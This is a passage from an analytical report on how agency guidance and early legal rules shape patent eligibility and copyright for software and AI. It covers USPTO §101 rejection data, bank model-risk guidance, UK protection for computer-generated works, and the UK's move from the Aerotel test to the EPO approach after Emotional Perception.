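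Three weeks after publishing these findings, Crouch discovered that his data had left out some of the longest office actions and many other rejections. Crouch (2026), in *Revisiting Sixteen Years of §101 After a Data Correction*, reports that the rebound was larger than he had thought. By mid-2025, about 15.5% of all rejections cited section 101, close to the peak before the 2019 guidance.

This weakens the simplest interpretation of the experiment. Examiners worked from much the same text in 2020 and 2025 but rejected far more applications in 2025, so the text cannot have been the only influence on them. The training that came with the guidance and the director's known preference for fewer rejections may have mattered as much as the wording.

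A second test began in September 2025, when the panel that included director John Squires decided *Ex parte Desjardins*. The Office's appeal board quickly responded by upholding fewer rejections. Borella and DeGroft (2026) counted 977 appeals in 2025 that depended on *Alice*. The board upheld 88.3% of the rejections in the first nine months and 75.4% in the last three. In technology center 2100, one of three that often handle AI, it upheld only 48.3% in those last three months, compared with 75–86% in earlier years.

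*PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires* (Crouch, 2026) reports that outright reversals had mostly been between 8% and 12% of appeals each month, then rose to 18% in October and 29% in November. Many judges had left the board that year, but Crouch later found that new judges were not responsible for the increase. The same judges were reversing more often, and their average individual reversal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3%.

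Examiners changed much less. In Crouch's corrected data, their rejection rate fell under Squires and his predecessor, but only slightly compared with the rise since 2019. Crouch thinks examiners respond more to structured guidance and training than to board decisions and directors' speeches. The Office's August 2025 memo to examiners also gave them little reason to change, since it was "not intended to announce any new USPTO practice or procedure", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Memorandum Reminding Examiners Regarding Subject Matter Eligibility Evaluation* (2025).

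It is too early to say that the 2025 changes failed to reach examiners. The Office added *Desjardins* to the examiners' manual only in December 2025, and Crouch's corrected data end in May 2026. A change in one field could also barely move his overall rate. For example, Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) argues that the Office has recently treated AI inventions more favorably than it had in years.

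Crouch goes further and argues that examiners follow the Office's policy more closely than Supreme Court doctrine. His strongest example is *Mayo* (2012), the source of the *Alice* test, which barely changed the overall rejection rate. But Chien and Wu (2018) found in *Decoding Patentable Subject Matter* that the rejection rate for medical diagnostics, the subject of *Mayo*, rose from 7% to 32% within a month. Examiners evidently can react quickly to a court decision when it clearly concerns their own field.

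### When the law protecting software shifts

Economists have also studied how companies respond when software protection becomes stronger or weaker. Courts made most of those changes, so the studies provide less evidence about the effects of guidance.

Lerner and Zhu (2007), in *What is the Impact of Software Patent Shifts?*, studied how companies responded to *Lotus v. Borland*, the 1995 decision that denied copyright to a spreadsheet's menu commands. They reasoned that if patents and copyright are substitutes, companies that lost copyright protection should apply for more patents. They found that the affected companies sped up their patenting more than other companies did. They also found little evidence of harm, and heavier reliance on patents was associated with some better results for the companies.

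*Resources for economists*, a page on the campaign wiki End Software Patents, calls this an optimistic spin on null results. The criticism has some merit, because failing to find harm doesn't show that there was none. But the wiki opposes software patents, and the page leaves out the study's main finding, that companies switched from one kind of protection to another.

Timing is a more serious problem. The Patent Office was making software easier to patent in the same years, and Hall and MacGarvie (2009) point out that the most important expansion of patentability, in 1994 and 1995, coincided exactly with the arrival of the internet. They call weighing the benefits of software patents against their costs "a formidable, perhaps impossible, task". If the companies that *Lotus* affected were also better placed to benefit from the internet, they might have filed more patents anyway.

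*An Empirical Look at Software Patents* (2007), by James Bessen and Robert Hunt, identified software patents by searching for words such as "software" and found that they had grown to about 15% of all US patents. Large manufacturers owned most of them, while software publishers owned only about 5%. Research spending and the number of programmers had not grown nearly enough to explain the increase, so Bessen and Hunt inferred that software patents had become more cost-effective. They also found that companies that relied more on software patents did less research relative to their size.

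Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten argued that the data did not support an early draft's conclusions about research. A keyword search will inevitably include some patents that are not really for software and miss some software patents. Courts had also strengthened patents of every kind since the early 1980s. The study documents a large change in what companies did, but it cannot separate the effect of the Office's guidelines from that of the court decisions behind them.

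*Alice* gave researchers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, Acikalin and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to estimate how much of each company's patent portfolio the decision put at risk. Affected companies of all sizes then patented less, but the large ones benefited while small ones faced more competition. A narrower rule on software patents can therefore help some companies and hurt others, so it is hard to say whether the Patent Office's old resistance to software patents held the industry back.

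### Why people follow guidance they could ignore

Counts of rejections show what officials do but not why the people they regulate go along with it. Parrillo addressed that question by interviewing people from government, industry and nonprofit groups, in fields including drugs, the environment, banking and workplace safety. He did the interviews in 2016 and 2017 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work.

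Parrillo found that the pressure to comply depends on how an agency deals with the people it regulates:

- For a company that needs approval, such as a drug maker, delay alone can be very costly.
- A bank deals with the same supervisors for years, and a fight over one document could damage that relationship.
- Many companies employ compliance staff whose training and professional standing give them reasons to treat guidance as if it were law.
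- A company that an agency can only penalize afterward has to weigh the chance of getting caught, the cost of defending itself and the size of the penalty. Where inspections are rare and fines small, it can more easily take the risk.

These differences affect how to fix the problem. Parrillo (2018) told a House committee that reforms should be made agency by agency or program by program, after experiments at that level. By then, the Administrative Conference had issued general advice on easing the pressure. Levin writes in *The Binding Effect of Interpretive Rules* that this advice drew on the study.

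In-depth interviews can uncover motives that databases don't record, but they cannot show how common each motive is. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, describes the method as more fluid and informal than a statistical survey. Parrillo also found many of his interviewees through referrals, so the sample may lean toward people with strong opinions about guidance. Interviewees on both sides had reasons to slant their answers, since companies want more freedom and officials want to appear flexible.

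Patent applicants need the office's approval, so if Parrillo is right, most will change their claims to suit the examiner. Many refuse, and Borella and DeGroft counted 977 appeals in 2025, the most in the five years they have studied and well above the previous high of 708, even though applicants had been losing almost nine in ten. But applicants have usually tried to satisfy the examiner before they appeal, and the count leaves out everyone who narrowed their claims or gave up instead.

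### What banks told regulators about AI

In March 2021, five federal financial regulators asked the public how financial institutions were using AI and whether existing rules and guidance needed clarifying. They listed SR 11-7 among the documents that might apply. Bank trade groups generally answered that the existing guidance was flexible enough and asked the regulators not to write separate rules for AI. Consumer and civil rights groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, wanted more, such as an expectation that banks check their models for discrimination as part of model risk management.

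Each side's answer suited its interests. Large banks had already paid for validation teams under SR 11-7, and a new rule would have meant paying again. Civil rights groups could more easily have challenged a lender that had to test its models and keep the results. The banks' defense of the old guidance is still informative, because they could have asked the regulators to drop it. But they were writing before ChatGPT, mostly about models that make predictions, which SR 11-7 fit well. Complaints that the guidance was slowing banks' use of language models came later.

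The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* (2025) that financial regulators were mainly supervising AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. But it considered the credit union regulator's guidance on models too limited in scope and detail, and recommended that the agency write fuller guidance.

Comparing banks with credit unions, which have much thinner guidance, is a weak test of whether SR 11-7 seriously slowed banks' adoption of AI. Most credit unions are small and buy their software from outside suppliers, so they would probably lag behind large banks under any guidance. A count of AI projects at similar banks on either side of the $30 billion threshold in the 2026 guidance would be more convincing, especially if it began before April 2026.

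### Where the counts and the documents disagree

The statistics support the documentary record on who controls patent eligibility. The Office could quickly change what its examiners did, but courts went on applying their own version of the law. The interviews help explain why the OCC had to tell community banks that yearly validation was optional.

The documents are a poor guide to how strictly officials apply them. The patent manual shows little change between 2020 and mid-2025, but rejections were climbing back toward their old peak during that time. So far, the 2019 guidance, which did not have the force of law, has had a far larger effect than *Desjardins*, which examiners must follow.

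For the older history, usually only the documents survive. The recent data show that examiners may barely change their practice when the Patent Office announces a new position without retraining them. This makes it more plausible that examiners kept rejecting programs after the Office withdrew its 1968 guidelines.

The Copyright Office has never relaxed the human authorship rule, so copyright has not had a test like the one in 2019. If the Office decided that detailed prompts could make someone an author, applicants would have less reason to disclaim AI-generated material, and the Office could see within months how many had stopped.

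## Comparison between countries that started from different rules

When a rule has never changed, as with the human authorship rule in US copyright, researchers can compare countries instead of comparing policy before and after a change. If countries with different early rules now treat AI differently, the early rules may be the reason. If they treat it alike, those rules probably mattered less, or at least were not very hard to abandon.

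Countries also differ in their courts, industries and treaty commitments, any of which could create or hide a difference in later policy. Some countries copy others' rules. Ireland and New Zealand took their rules on computer-made works from Britain, so the three are closer to one case than to three. Countries that share a treaty may converge only because the treaty requires it.

### Britain gives authorless works an owner

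In the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the UK Parliament gave copyright to works that a computer generates without a human author. Section 9(3) treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author. The copyright lasts 50 years from creation, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for an ordinary work, and it carries no moral rights, such as the right to be named.

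Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, traces the question of who is the author of a computer-made work to the Whitford committee, which reviewed British copyright law for the government and reported in 1977. A minister later told Parliament that the report needed more public discussion before any bill (Hansard, 1980). A consultation paper followed in 1981. In a policy paper of April 1986, the Department of Trade and Industry named three possible authors: whoever wrote the program, whoever supplied the data, and whoever ran the computer. It found that the lack of a special rule had caused "no practical problems" and advised against making one. Whoever had supplied the essential skill and labor would own the work, and if nobody had, there would be no copyright.

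Two years later Parliament made a special rule anyway, in section 9(3). According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the trade secretary, Lord Young, presented it as the world's first copyright legislation to address artificial intelligence specifically, and wanted people to invest in AI with confidence. The government had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Section 9(3) was therefore premature in the same sense as the US Copyright Office's early remarks, but it was legislation, and it went against the responsible department's 1986 recommendation.

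### A pool game and a contradiction

In 2021, Goold knew of only one case that had interpreted the rule, *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006). Nova made a video game called Pocket Money, in which the player pots balls on a pool table. The program built each frame by laying stored pictures of the balls and cue over a picture of the table. The judge, David Kitchin, held that the game's designer had either created the frames himself or counted as their author under section 9(3), because he had devised how the elements looked, set the rules for combining them and written the program. Kitchin did not have to decide which. He found that the player, who turned the cue and timed the shot, had contributed no artistic skill and had made none of the arrangements for creating the frames.

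This leaves it unclear who would own a picture from an image generator. The developer wrote the program, like Nova's designer, but the person who types the prompt decides, at least roughly, what a particular picture will show. That person also resembles the player, though, in using a system that someone else built. The UK government thinks the owner will usually be the person who wrote the prompt, but no court appears to have decided the question.

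A more fundamental problem is that section 9(3) may not protect anything. It covers only original literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works. Under a test UK law took from the European Union, a work is original if it is its author's own intellectual creation and reflects free and creative choices. But a work is computer-generated only if it has no human author, which means nobody made those choices and the work is not original. If a person did make them, that person already has an ordinary copyright, which lasts longer and includes moral rights.

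Goold concludes that the section is either redundant or an exception to the originality requirement that nobody has justified. He thinks the contradiction was there from the start, because the older British test of skill, labor and judgment also assumed a person. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Contradictions of computer-generated works protection* (2023) likewise calls the section a "curious failure". The government doubts that a court would treat the section as redundant, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect. That prediction is probably right, but it leaves judges to invent a meaning for originality without an author.

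### Returning to the advice of 1986

The government has asked the public about the rule more than once. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022) describes an earlier consultation on whether the rule struck the right balance in rewarding investment in AI, after which the rule stayed in place. The latest consultation opened in December 2024 and received 11,520 responses. Fewer than half addressed computer-generated works, and among the online respondents who did, 78% opposed keeping the current protection.

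Many of those responses came from the creative industries, which do not want to compete with AI output, so the percentage is a poor guide to public opinion. It is more informative that few AI companies gave detailed views, because Parliament had meant to encourage them. OpenAI said that removal would not affect it because it claims no copyright in what its models produce. About a third of respondents answered a question on how removal would affect their own organization, and 41% of those expected some harm but offered little hard evidence.

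In March 2026 the government proposed removing the protection unless evidence of its value emerges. It had found little sign that anyone uses the protection, and AI has made such works so cheap to produce that their makers hardly need a legal incentive. Works that people create with AI assistance would keep their copyright. The proposal returns roughly to what government officials advised in 1986, but Parliament would still have to repeal the section.

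Section 9(3) shows that a rule's legal form is a poor guide to how hard the rule is to abandon. A statute should be harder to abandon than an examination manual, but few people seem to rely on this one, so repealing it would disrupt little. Its influence abroad may last longer. Besides Ireland and New Zealand, the government lists India, Hong Kong and Singapore as having similar rules, which courts there have also barely tested.

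### China decides without an early rule

China has no special provision on computer-generated works, so its courts apply general copyright law. According to the UK government's report, the plaintiff in *Li v. Liu* (2023) made a picture with an AI tool and posted it online, and the defendant reposted it. The court found infringement because the plaintiff had determined some of the picture's details through prompts. In another case, the plaintiff had edited an AI image with other software, and two businesses that used the picture without permission had to pay compensation. Chinese courts have not accepted all such claims.

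| | Early rule | Picture with no human author | Picture that someone shaped with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human author required | No copyright | Copyright Office says prompts alone are not enough; Allen's case is pending |
| United Kingdom | Person who made the arrangements counts as author | 50 years on paper; government proposes repeal | Ordinary copyright if the person's choices make it original |
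| European Union | No special rule | Probably no copyright | Depends on the person's free and creative choices |
| China | No special rule | No special protection | Courts have protected some |

These countries' rules on wholly machine-made pictures are converging. The EU is the most useful comparison because its Court of Justice tied originality to human creativity without a Copyright Office manual to follow. This makes it more likely that US law would have required a human author even if the Office had written nothing in 1965 or 1973. The evidence is not fully independent, since European and American lawyers both inherited a much older idea of authors as people.

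Wholly AI-generated music is an exception, because its recordings could still have copyright if section 9(3) were repealed. British law protects sound recordings as investments, whether or not anyone was creative, so a recording of birdsong qualifies. Repeal would leave that protection in place.

The countries differ much more on prompts. The Chinese court in *Li v. Liu* accepted something close to Jason Allen's argument in Colorado. Chinese judges had no old division between instrument and author. That difference in early doctrine is not enough to explain the American refusal, because the Copyright Office could change its view of prompts while keeping the human authorship rule.

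Differences in procedure may explain as much as differences in rules. The Chinese judges were dealing with a defendant who had used someone else's picture without permission, and a finding of no copyright would have let the defendant keep using it for free. An examiner at the US Copyright Office sees only an applicant who wants exclusive rights against everyone. A US court might be more sympathetic to a claim of authorship based on prompts in a lawsuit against someone who copied the work, but people usually need a decision from the Office before they can sue.

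The UK government also points out that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without any special protection for machine-made works. This is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because both countries have far larger technology industries for other reasons. It does suggest that investors did not need the confidence Lord Young hoped to give them.

### Europe excludes programs "as such"

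Software patents allow a second comparison, because European governments adopted an exclusion for programs like the one Congress had dropped. According to CMS's *Court of Appeal reviews patentability of business methods and computer programs*, Article 52 of the European Patent Convention of 1973 lists things that are not inventions, including programs for computers and methods for performing mental acts. It excludes them only "as such". The UK copied the list into its Patents Act 1977.

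The two words left the European Patent Office (EPO), which grants patents under the convention, much room for interpretation. In 1985 it revised its examiners' guidelines so that a claim which made a technical contribution would not fail merely because it involved a program, and its appeal boards took a similar approach. By 1994 the EPO could write that its approach had "offered wide scope for patenting software technology", in an annual report quoted in *The United States Moves Ahead of the European Union in Patent Protection* (1996). That article still described European countries as barred by treaty from granting software patents, as the treaty's text alone would suggest, and predicted that American developers would benefit from the US Patent Office's change of attitude.

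The boards reasoned that everything on the list is abstract or non-technical, so an invention must have technical character. They later settled on a test with three stages. Take a claim to a server that sets insurance premiums with a new formula:

1. *Does the claim involve any hardware?* A server is hardware, so the claim is to an invention and the exclusion does not apply.
2. *Which features contribute to its technical character?* The formula solves a business problem, not a technical one, so the examiner sets it aside.
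3. *Is what remains new and inventive?* Only an ordinary server that receives data and returns a number remains, so the claim fails as obvious.

A similar formula that controlled a car's brakes would help solve a technical problem, so the examiner would count it at the third stage and it could support a patent. The exclusion of programs therefore blocks almost no applications at the first stage, but examiners use the idea behind it to decide which features count later.

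### Britain's detour through *Aerotel*

British judges applied the same words differently. In *Aerotel Ltd v Telco Holdings Ltd* (2006), the Court of Appeal told courts to interpret the claim, identify what it added to existing knowledge, ask whether that addition fell solely within the excluded subject matter, and check whether it was technical. The insurance server would fail this test at the third step, before a court considered whether it was obvious.

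The judges took this separate path because they considered themselves bound by their court's own earlier decisions, as Bainbridge explains in *Court of Appeal parts company with the EPO on software patents*. He feared serious economic consequences for the software industry. Corcoran (2026), in *UK Assessment of Computer Implemented Inventions moves closer to EPO Practice*, notes that the judges also called European law unsettled and warned that Britain might have to reconsider once the Enlarged Board of Appeal, the EPO's highest panel, had ruled.

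An EPO board rejected *Aerotel* the next month. The EPO's president then put the question to the Enlarged Board, which declined to answer because it saw no real conflict in the case law. The Enlarged Board did not firmly endorse the "any hardware" test until G 1/19. The *Aerotel* test lasted almost twenty years, although the court that set it had described it as open to revision.

*Aerotel* could last because it seemed to do little harm. Several British judges, including Kitchin, said that it and the EPO's test should usually lead to the same result. On that view, it was close to Liebowitz and Margolis's first degree of path dependence, in which a habit persists without doing much harm. One reader of Corcoran's article points to a possible exception, a 2007 ruling on a gambling system that needed fewer processing and data transmission steps for each bet. The judge accepted that these advantages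 could be technical, but disregarded them because they followed from a business method. The reader thinks they might have counted under the EPO's test.

### *Emotional Perception*: is a neural network a program?

Emotional Perception AI applied to patent a system that recommends music and other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. The system uses a neural network, which adjusts its own settings during training. An official at the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) refused the application because it claimed a computer program. The High Court disagreed, but the Court of Appeal restored the refusal. All three applied the test from *Aerotel*.

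The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), decided unanimously on February 11, answered three questions:

- *Should courts still follow* Aerotel*?* No. The test mixed the question of whether something is an invention with the separate questions of whether it is new and inventive. Slaughter and May's *Emotions run high in UK Supreme Court as Aerotel approach rejected* quotes the judges' strongest reason, which was that the Enlarged Board had "emphatically rejected" it.
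- *Is a neural network a program for a computer?* Yes. The company argued that the exclusion was about conventional digital computers. The judges replied that a computer can use any technology, including analogue or quantum devices, and that a network's weights and structure are instructions for manipulating data. It makes no difference that training produced them instead of a programmer, or that a manufacturer has fixed them permanently in a chip.
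- *Does the exclusion therefore apply?* No. The network has to run on some kind of hardware, so the claim is to an invention.

The company won its appeal, although the Supreme Court rejected its argument about neural networks. The court did not grant a patent. It sent the application back to the UKIPO because nobody in Britain had yet worked out how to decide which features contribute to technical character. Keltie's *The impact of UKIPO examination guidance for CIIs on inventive step assessment* (2026) reported in July that the application was under examination again. Another reader of Corcoran's article writes that the matching European application is likely to fail, partly because it gives no concrete structure for the network.

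The judges made the change while accepting that it might be disruptive. They were not strictly bound by the EPO, but Keystone Law's *Emotional Perception* quotes them as saying that national courts should "seek a uniform interpretation" of the convention. They abandoned *Aerotel* partly because the EPO had kept rejecting it. A country outside the convention would not have faced that pressure, which limits what the convergence can prove.

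### How quickly the office followed

Five months later, the UKIPO implemented the ruling by telling examiners, in *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), to stop using *Aerotel* and to disregard the sections of their manual on excluded inventions. Examiners may now object to a claim as excluded only if it involves no technical means at all. They may consult the EPO's guidelines, which do not bind them, to decide which features are technical.

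An early decision suggests that examiners found the change harder to apply than the instructions imply. FLIR Belgium had applied to patent a gauge for ships' displays that shows only the relevant part of the dial, such as a narrow range around the current wind angle. When the reading crosses a threshold, the gauge shifts to another part after a short delay that prevents flickering. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) reports that the examiner, applying the new test, set aside nearly every feature of the gauge as mere presentation of information.

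A more senior official restored most of the features. Citing an EPO decision about hiding advertisements from drivers near road junctions, the official reasoned that preventing flicker also reduces distraction and so serves a technical purpose. The official excluded only three features, including an animated transition that just looked attractive. The examiner now has to reconsider whether the gauge is inventive. One case is not enough to tell whether this examiner was carrying over habits from *Aerotel* or was simply unfamiliar with the new test.

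Britain has still not adopted the whole European method. Its courts keep their own test for whether an invention is obvious, while the EPO starts from a technical problem and asks whether the solution was obvious. CMS's *UK patent practice note about search and examination* adds that the Unified Patent Court, which many EU countries share, filters out non-technical features only after looking at earlier inventions. Wolters Kluwer's *UK Supreme Court changes the approach to patentability of Computer Implemented Inventions* finds it unclear whether the Supreme Court's ruling makes patents easier or harder to get overall.

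### Opposite texts, similar results

European patent law has a written exclusion for computer programs and US law does not, but both systems grant some software patents and refuse others. In both, an AI claim has a better chance if it improves how a machine works than if it applies an ordinary model to a commercial problem. The US Patent Office's example of a neural network that blocks malicious traffic would probably pass the EPO's test too, for much the same reason. The match is rough, since American judges have been stricter than the Patent Office, but it is evidence that the early rules did not strongly lock in later policy. The EPO and its boards were able to change the effect of the 1973 exclusion without changing its text.

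But they did have to work around that text. Member governments have left programs on the list, and lawyers in *Emotional Perception* argued for years over whether a neural network counts as one, although the answer no longer matters at the first stage.

The clearest lasting difference is whether a weak claim has to be compared with earlier inventions before it is refused. Examiners applying the EPO's test, and now the British one, usually have to make that comparison. One of Corcoran's readers complains that UK examiners had been using *Aerotel* to avoid searching for earlier inventions, as US examiners did in the 1960s with their own eligibility rules. US judges can still reject a patent as an abstract idea without that comparison, and no treaty body is pressing them to reconsider.
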